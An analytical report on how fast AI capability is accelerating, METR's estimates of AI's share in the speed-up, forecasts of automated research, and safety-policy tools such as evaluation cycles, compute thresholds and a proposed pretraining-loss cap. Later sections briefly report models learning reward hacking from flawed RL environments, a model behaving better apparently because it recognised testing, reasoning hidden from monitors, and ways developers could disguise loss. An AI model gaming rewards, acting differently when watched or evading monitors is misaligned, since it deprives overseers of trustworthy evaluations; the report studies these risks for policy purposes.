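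METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

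The estimated speed-up depends heavily on when the faster period is assumed to start. In Anthropic's figures from spring 2026, placing the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5 gives growth of 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after, a 1.86-fold increase. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that moving the break to the next model, Opus 4.6, gives growth of 67.4 points a year after the break, 4.28 times the rate before it. The higher figure depends almost entirely on one strong model, Mythos Preview, released two months after Opus 4.6.

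A single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the underlying pace, could explain the scores of public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation. A jump combined with a faster pace remains possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

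When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4-fold. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the scores were too low, part of the 1.9-fold acceleration is an artefact.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI.

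Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. Some of the remaining evidence suggests causes other than AI. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. Another preferred a non-AI explanation that is redacted in the public version.

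Anthropic's figures from the summer roughly agree with METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

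If AI really has doubled the overall pace, it must have multiplied researchers' work by far more than two. Cotra reasons in three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as software. If compute grows as before, software progress has to be about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
2. Labour is only half of the research input, so it has to rise by the square of that, or 4- to 9-fold.
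3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for today is about 10-fold.

For example, if r is 1.2, tripling software efficiency each year requires effort to grow 2.5-fold a year. Doubling that pace means ninefold progress a year, which requires 6.25-fold growth in effort. If staff and chips still supply 2.5-fold growth, AI has to supply another 2.5-fold. If AI initially doubles total effort, its uplift must therefore rise to 2 × √2.5, or about 3.2 times, after six months. Because labour counts for only half, that requires 3.2², or about 10, times the labour.

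Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12-fold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. Direct measurements of their work suggest less.

### Measured effects on coding

Randomised trials give the cleanest evidence, but they cover older models and developers outside AI labs. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a follow-up that METR (2026) described in February, developers from the original study took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, which means they worked 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. The confidence intervals for both follow-up results include no effect.

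These results probably understate the gain. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they didn't want to work without AI. Many also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. For both reasons, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method unreliable.

Output inside the companies has grown much more. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) converted the figure into an uplift for researchers. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, the simplest formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8-fold. If AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code, the uplift is 2.3- to 2.7-fold. If half of the new code is padding, the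 real increase in code is fourfold and the uplift is only 2-fold.

Under Cotra's formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes software progress √2.8, or 1.7, times as fast. If training compute grows fivefold a year, total progress speeds up 1.25-fold when software normally contributes 2.5-fold a year, and 1.4-fold when it contributes tenfold. Neither speedup is close to twofold, possibly because uplift grew quickly between spring and October, or because AI explains less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

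Staff surveys don't settle whether AI progress speeds itself up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the average coding uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25-fold to 4-fold in seven months. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic survey, noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get, and recommended a larger sample and finer response options. The rise is probably more informative than either figure alone, because a constant tendency to exaggerate would affect both surveys.

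More code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to a study in which slow human review took up the time that coding agents saved, so developers wrote more code without shipping more software. Epoch AI tries to measure effort instead of volume in its data on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

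### A late gain from reinforcement learning

Anthropic's acceleration may instead come from large-scale reinforcement learning (RL), which sped up OpenAI's progress a year earlier. nostalgebraist argues that if OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025 had separate causes, the rate of improvement in the industry's best models should have doubled twice, to four times its pre-2024 level. Instead, each company's rate has doubled once. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's doubling, so they aren't needed to explain a similar one at Anthropic.

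This account fits the timing well, and METR partly agrees, since it also thinks non-AI factors drove much of the acceleration in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why the faster pace has continued. METR still gave AI most of the credit after seeing Anthropic's data on RL, which counts against nostalgebraist's reading, but its argument for this is secret.

Data from OpenAI give some support to the sceptics. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so AI should be speeding up research at both companies by a similar amount. OpenAI's charts show that its researchers' use of coding tools and tokens has grown about tenfold since July and code per contributor perhaps eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off.

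A compute bottleneck would explain why the number of experiments stayed flat. AI can write the code for more tests, but the chips to run them are already busy. Progress could still be getting faster if researchers are choosing better experiments or running larger ones. But the flat count is a reason to doubt that writing eight times as much code leads to anywhere near eight times as much research.

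OpenAI's sharp fall in pretraining loss in 2026 doesn't settle the dispute either, because the company was probably recovering from a stall, as gw argues. Pachocki considers an avalanche of pretraining advances conceivable from 2027, but this is still only a possibility.

Future scores should show which of the two readings is right. Anthropic's growth would stay near 29 AECI points a year or fall if RL gave a one-time lift, but would rise if the feedback loop were getting stronger. If the pace rose steadily from 29 to 58 points a year over the next twelve months, scores would end about 14 points above the current trend. After six months, the difference would be less than 4 points, which one unusually strong model could produce by chance.

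### Forecasts after METR's report

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, to move its forecasts much earlier. In that scenario, AI automates its own research during 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

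They reached this forecast by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Recent progress continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| AI's share of Anthropic's research tasks keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

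The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely on the same METR estimate or Anthropic's figures. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, most of the dates move later. The February date also depends on earlier history. If the full model must match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well, its forecast is later, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly from May to November than in most runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up.

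The group's August method shows how much the dates depend on today's uplift. It assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20, the level at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the uplift in August was 1.2, near the top of METR's trial results, the same calculation gives May 2029. With an uplift of 2 but a doubling time of 3.6 months, it gives November 2027.

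### How earlier forecasts did

Some of the AI Futures Project's predictions have been too high and others too low. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later revised the overall pace to 75%. They had predicted that the best model would score 85% on a software benchmark by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.

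Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had slipped to late 2029. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved it to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and by August it was November 2027. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. If METR is right, the group expected too much progress in 2025 and too little in 2026.

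Others also expected less. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up.

Some researchers still expect full automation much later than the AI Futures Project does. In a November debate introduced by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. A comparison of median dates alone would miss the substantial chance Erdil gives to an early explosion.

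Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how quickly a careful extrapolation can fail. In January, Cotra expected the best time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and it solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. Cotra then raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours.

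In November, METR measured GPT-6 Astra at about a work week on its new tasks. If that means 40 hours, it is well above Cotra's median forecast from January but far below the revised guess a month later. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between and newer models may do better. But it suggests that the January forecast was too low and that the revised one may have been too high.

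## Judging whether the pace matters for safety

Since 2025, some forecasts of AI progress have been too fast and others too slow, so developers and regulators have to plan safety work without knowing the pace in advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants AI companies to slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. One way to test whether prevention is keeping up is to compare the time between safety checks with the time capability takes to double. The pace matters for safety when capability grows more between two checks than the checks allow for.

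### Evaluation cycles and doubling times

A check allows for growth by leaving a margin. Suppose a developer believes that a model could do serious damage on its own once its time horizon reaches 40 hours. The developer tests a model with a horizon of 20 hours, approves it and schedules the next evaluation for six months later. The margin is twofold. If horizons double every d days and the next check comes after T days, the growth in between is

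2^(T/d)

On METR's trend since 2023, horizons double every 131 days, so they grow 2.6-fold in six months (about 182 days). By the next evaluation, the developer could have a model with a 52-hour horizon, well past the danger level. On the slower trend since 2019, horizons double every 196.5 days, so they grow 1.9-fold over the same period and the model's horizon reaches 38 hours, just inside the margin.

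| Doubling time | Rise in 3 months | Rise in 6 months | Rise in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |

If a trend doubles every d months, the longest cycle that a margin permits is d × log₂(margin) months. A fourfold margin equals two doublings, which take 13 months on the slowest of these trends and about 7 on the fastest.

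The margin also has to cover measurement error, which can be larger than the growth between tests. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate, a gap equal to ten and a half months of growth at a doubling time of 131 days. Testing twice as often would do little to reduce an error of that size.

Safety checks that wait for a model's release start too late. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's data, the company's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the AECI in November, while its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, that gap is nearly three months of progress. Anthropic's staff already use the stronger model, so outsiders who test only released models are about three months behind, however often they test.

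A developer can also tie safety evaluations to growth in compute instead of the calendar. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy called for evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, whichever came first. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes about six months, so the three-month rule applies first. The compute rule would apply first only if effective compute grew more than 256-fold (4⁴) a year.

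### How software progress erodes compute thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI notes in its report on such thresholds. The threshold stays fixed while software progress lowers the compute needed for a given capability. For a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today:

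| Yearly software progress | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

After two years, a developer could match a model trained at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold with one-ninth of the compute at the middle rate, or one-hundredth at the highest. A developer that stayed just under the threshold could by then train a model that would have needed about 9 × 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP with the original methods.

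Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a fifth of the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025. The guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5 therefore looks too high, unless that model is an exception.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心, and Anthropic has argued since June for 10²⁵ instead. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all require it.

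Growth in compute creates the opposite problem, because it pushes more models over any fixed threshold. In 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and concluded that regulators would have to handle many models or raise their thresholds. Raising the threshold suits a rule aimed at the few largest developers, but a rule aimed at one dangerous capability needs a falling threshold and would soon cover a great many models. By May 2025, Epoch AI had already counted at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, where the table's bottom row ends.

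Thresholds can also miss compute used outside pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law. Developers have since begun to rely on distillation, synthetic data and RL, and the rules often don't count that compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, sees a similar weakness in rules based on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, since a model can also improve by reasoning for longer when someone uses it.

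A compute threshold still has a practical advantage, because a developer can calculate the FLOP of a planned training run before it starts. That makes the threshold more useful for deciding which models to test than for judging which are safe.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Two months later Pachocki proposed a way to slow down. In Kaplan's summary, labs would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and no lab would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

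A loss limit avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, which is that a new method could reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute and keep the model under the threshold. Developers can also measure loss before RL begins, which gives an early warning. thezvi quotes Cotra calling perplexity a natural metric to set limits around.

Such a limit could apply soon. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's code, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November has reached 0.732. A limit of 0.70 would be at the upper end of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. If loss fell by 0.156 a year, the rate METR fitted to 2026, OpenAI would reach that limit in about two and a half months. If effective compute instead grew 10- to 15-fold a year under the law calibrated earlier (with an irreducible loss of 0.5), it would take eight to ten months.

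### Objections to a loss limit

Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses what RL adds. Faisal and 机器之心 give the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Loss gives a rough minimum for what a model can do after further training, but not a maximum.

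Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other training objectives, or let the test text differ in format from the training text. None of these changes has to hurt the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

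Even a crude trick could hide months of progress. If a developer scaled every correct token's probability down by 5% during the test, loss would rise by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, enough to hide four months of progress at the 2026 rate. An auditor with access to the model could catch this, but would find it harder to show that a developer chose an unusual training schedule to raise its loss. Keeping a capability index score low is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or deliberately misreport results.

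The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier RL. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks on which a model trains. A flawed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue the score by unwanted means, and Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to such flaws. Kaplan also presents automated audits of four models that went through later training together, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour:

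| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores fit the idea that stronger base models learn good behaviour more readily, but four models from one company provide little evidence. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

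OpenAI's safety argument for limiting pretraining specifically is that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts this finding, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its written reasoning on request better than earlier models did. Kaplan replies that better base models also make better monitors, and he considers unrestrained RL more dangerous. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a comparison showing which risk grows faster.

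In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also warns that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Capability might then jump as soon as they met the milestone and moved past the limit. Preventing this would require raising the limits in small steps, with a new check at each one.

### Anthropic's alternatives

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements: a model's capability once all its training is done, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which partly overlaps with this plan, proposes publishing AI's share of AI research, how well the company oversees its agents and how it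 divides its compute.

These measurements would have caught o3, but they come later than loss. By the time a developer can measure capability after RL, the model already exists and staff may be using it. They also require harder tests, because METR's tasks already don't measure the best models well. A developer that doesn't give a model enough time or the right tools will underestimate it. Using loss to decide when to prepare and capability to decide whether to proceed would cover more of the risk than either measurement alone.

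### How much a loss cap could slow progress

Ivanov's estimate that open-weight models improve 52% as fast with no change in perplexity gives a bound on what a cap could do. It comes from 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and the perplexity of its base model. At fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall:

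6.9 / 13.3 = 52%

If this holds for closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The 95% interval for the remaining speed is 35% to 75% of the current speed. If growth in the time horizon slowed in proportion, the six-month rise on the 131-day trend would drop from 2.6-fold to 1.65-fold (2.63^0.52), which is within a developer's twofold margin. At the upper end of the interval, the rise would be about 2.1-fold, slightly above that margin.

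The two companies' histories suggest that a cap might slow progress less than this. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, yet their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5 in eight months. That is about 16 points a year, as fast as Anthropic's overall trend before its recent acceleration. OpenAI's rise from GPT-4o to o3 was similar. Both happened when developers were first scaling up RL, so the gains may not repeat, but a cap would give every developer a strong reason to look for similar gains.

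### A six-week delay and longer waits

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

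Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a company's 42-day delay of a training run to make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive. Their median estimate is a postponement of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A small effect is plausible because the company can continue smaller experiments during the delay and then use better methods in the postponed run. The estimate doesn't measure the value of six more weeks of security and alignment work, which was the purpose of the delay.

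Amodei has also proposed a recurring wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model for its own AI research. Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both lengths in the AI Futures Project's latest model:

| Wait after each new model | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days |
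| 60 days | 126 days |

The delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait applies to each new model, but much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain. Researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

A waiting period makes more difference to the schedule of checks than these delays suggest. If evaluators can finish within 60 days, they can test each model before it starts helping to build the next. If the best model's time horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows only 1.4-fold in that time. Fourteen days is enough for automated tests, but METR's recent assessment of Anthropic took 77 days.

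Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is far shorter, so such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take, which can't be determined from the growth rates of compute and capability.

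### Real work and slow adoption

One argument against worrying about the pace is that the tests leave out some kinds of work. Epoch AI warns that AI progress may not have sped up on work that is hard to verify, and Naam found much shorter time horizons on real work.

A gap between tests and real work doesn't by itself make checks less urgent. If horizons on real work are a thirtieth as long but still double every 131 days, they grow 2.6-fold between six-monthly checks. The developer has more time before the first dangerous model, but can't wait any longer between checks after that. Slower growth on real work would allow more time between checks, and Naam finds that the gap is widening. The objection that tests overstate what models can do in real work is weaker for software research and cyberattacks, where much of the work resembles the tasks on which models have improved fastest.

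In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products and getting people to adopt them. They argue that adoption can take decades even when invention is fast, because it depends on how quickly people and institutions change. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners reorganised buildings and work around them.

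On this view, the interval between checks should depend on how quickly a system is adopted. If a hospital takes three years to bring a diagnostic system into routine use, six half-yearly reviews can take place before most patients encounter it. Regulators can also learn from small early failures. The argument is strong for medicine, law and other fields where institutions control what people may use. Slow adoption also makes sudden economy-wide disruption less likely.

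It applies less well to three cases:

- AI developers can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. A loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs no adoption outside the company.
- A criminal who uses a model to attack computer systems doesn't need an institution's approval.
- A business that has already built AI into its work can often switch to a newer model by changing a setting, so the second adoption is much faster than the first.

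Slow adoption therefore gives society more time to adjust to AI at work, but the companies that build AI still need frequent internal checks.

### Safety research done with AI

Fast progress could also help safety, because better models can do safety research and defend against other AI systems. Willison (2026) quotes Pachocki calling defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Powerful, aligned AI could secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time. Pachocki adds that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

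AI assistance improves safety overall only if it speeds up safety work more than capability research. If it cuts an evaluation cycle from six months to three, the growth between checks on the 131-day doubling trend drops from 2.6-fold to 1.6-fold. But if it also makes capability research twice as fast, the doubling time falls to about 65 days and the growth between checks returns to 2.6-fold.

Developers can influence that balance by giving safety researchers more staff, more compute or earlier access to new models. Some safety work will still be hard to speed up, because people have to decide which risks are acceptable and some failures appear only after months of ordinary use. Lifland doubts that companies are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI helping. If people need three months to review each new model and the horizon doubles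 every 65 days, the horizon will grow at least 2.6-fold between reviews, even if automated tests get faster.
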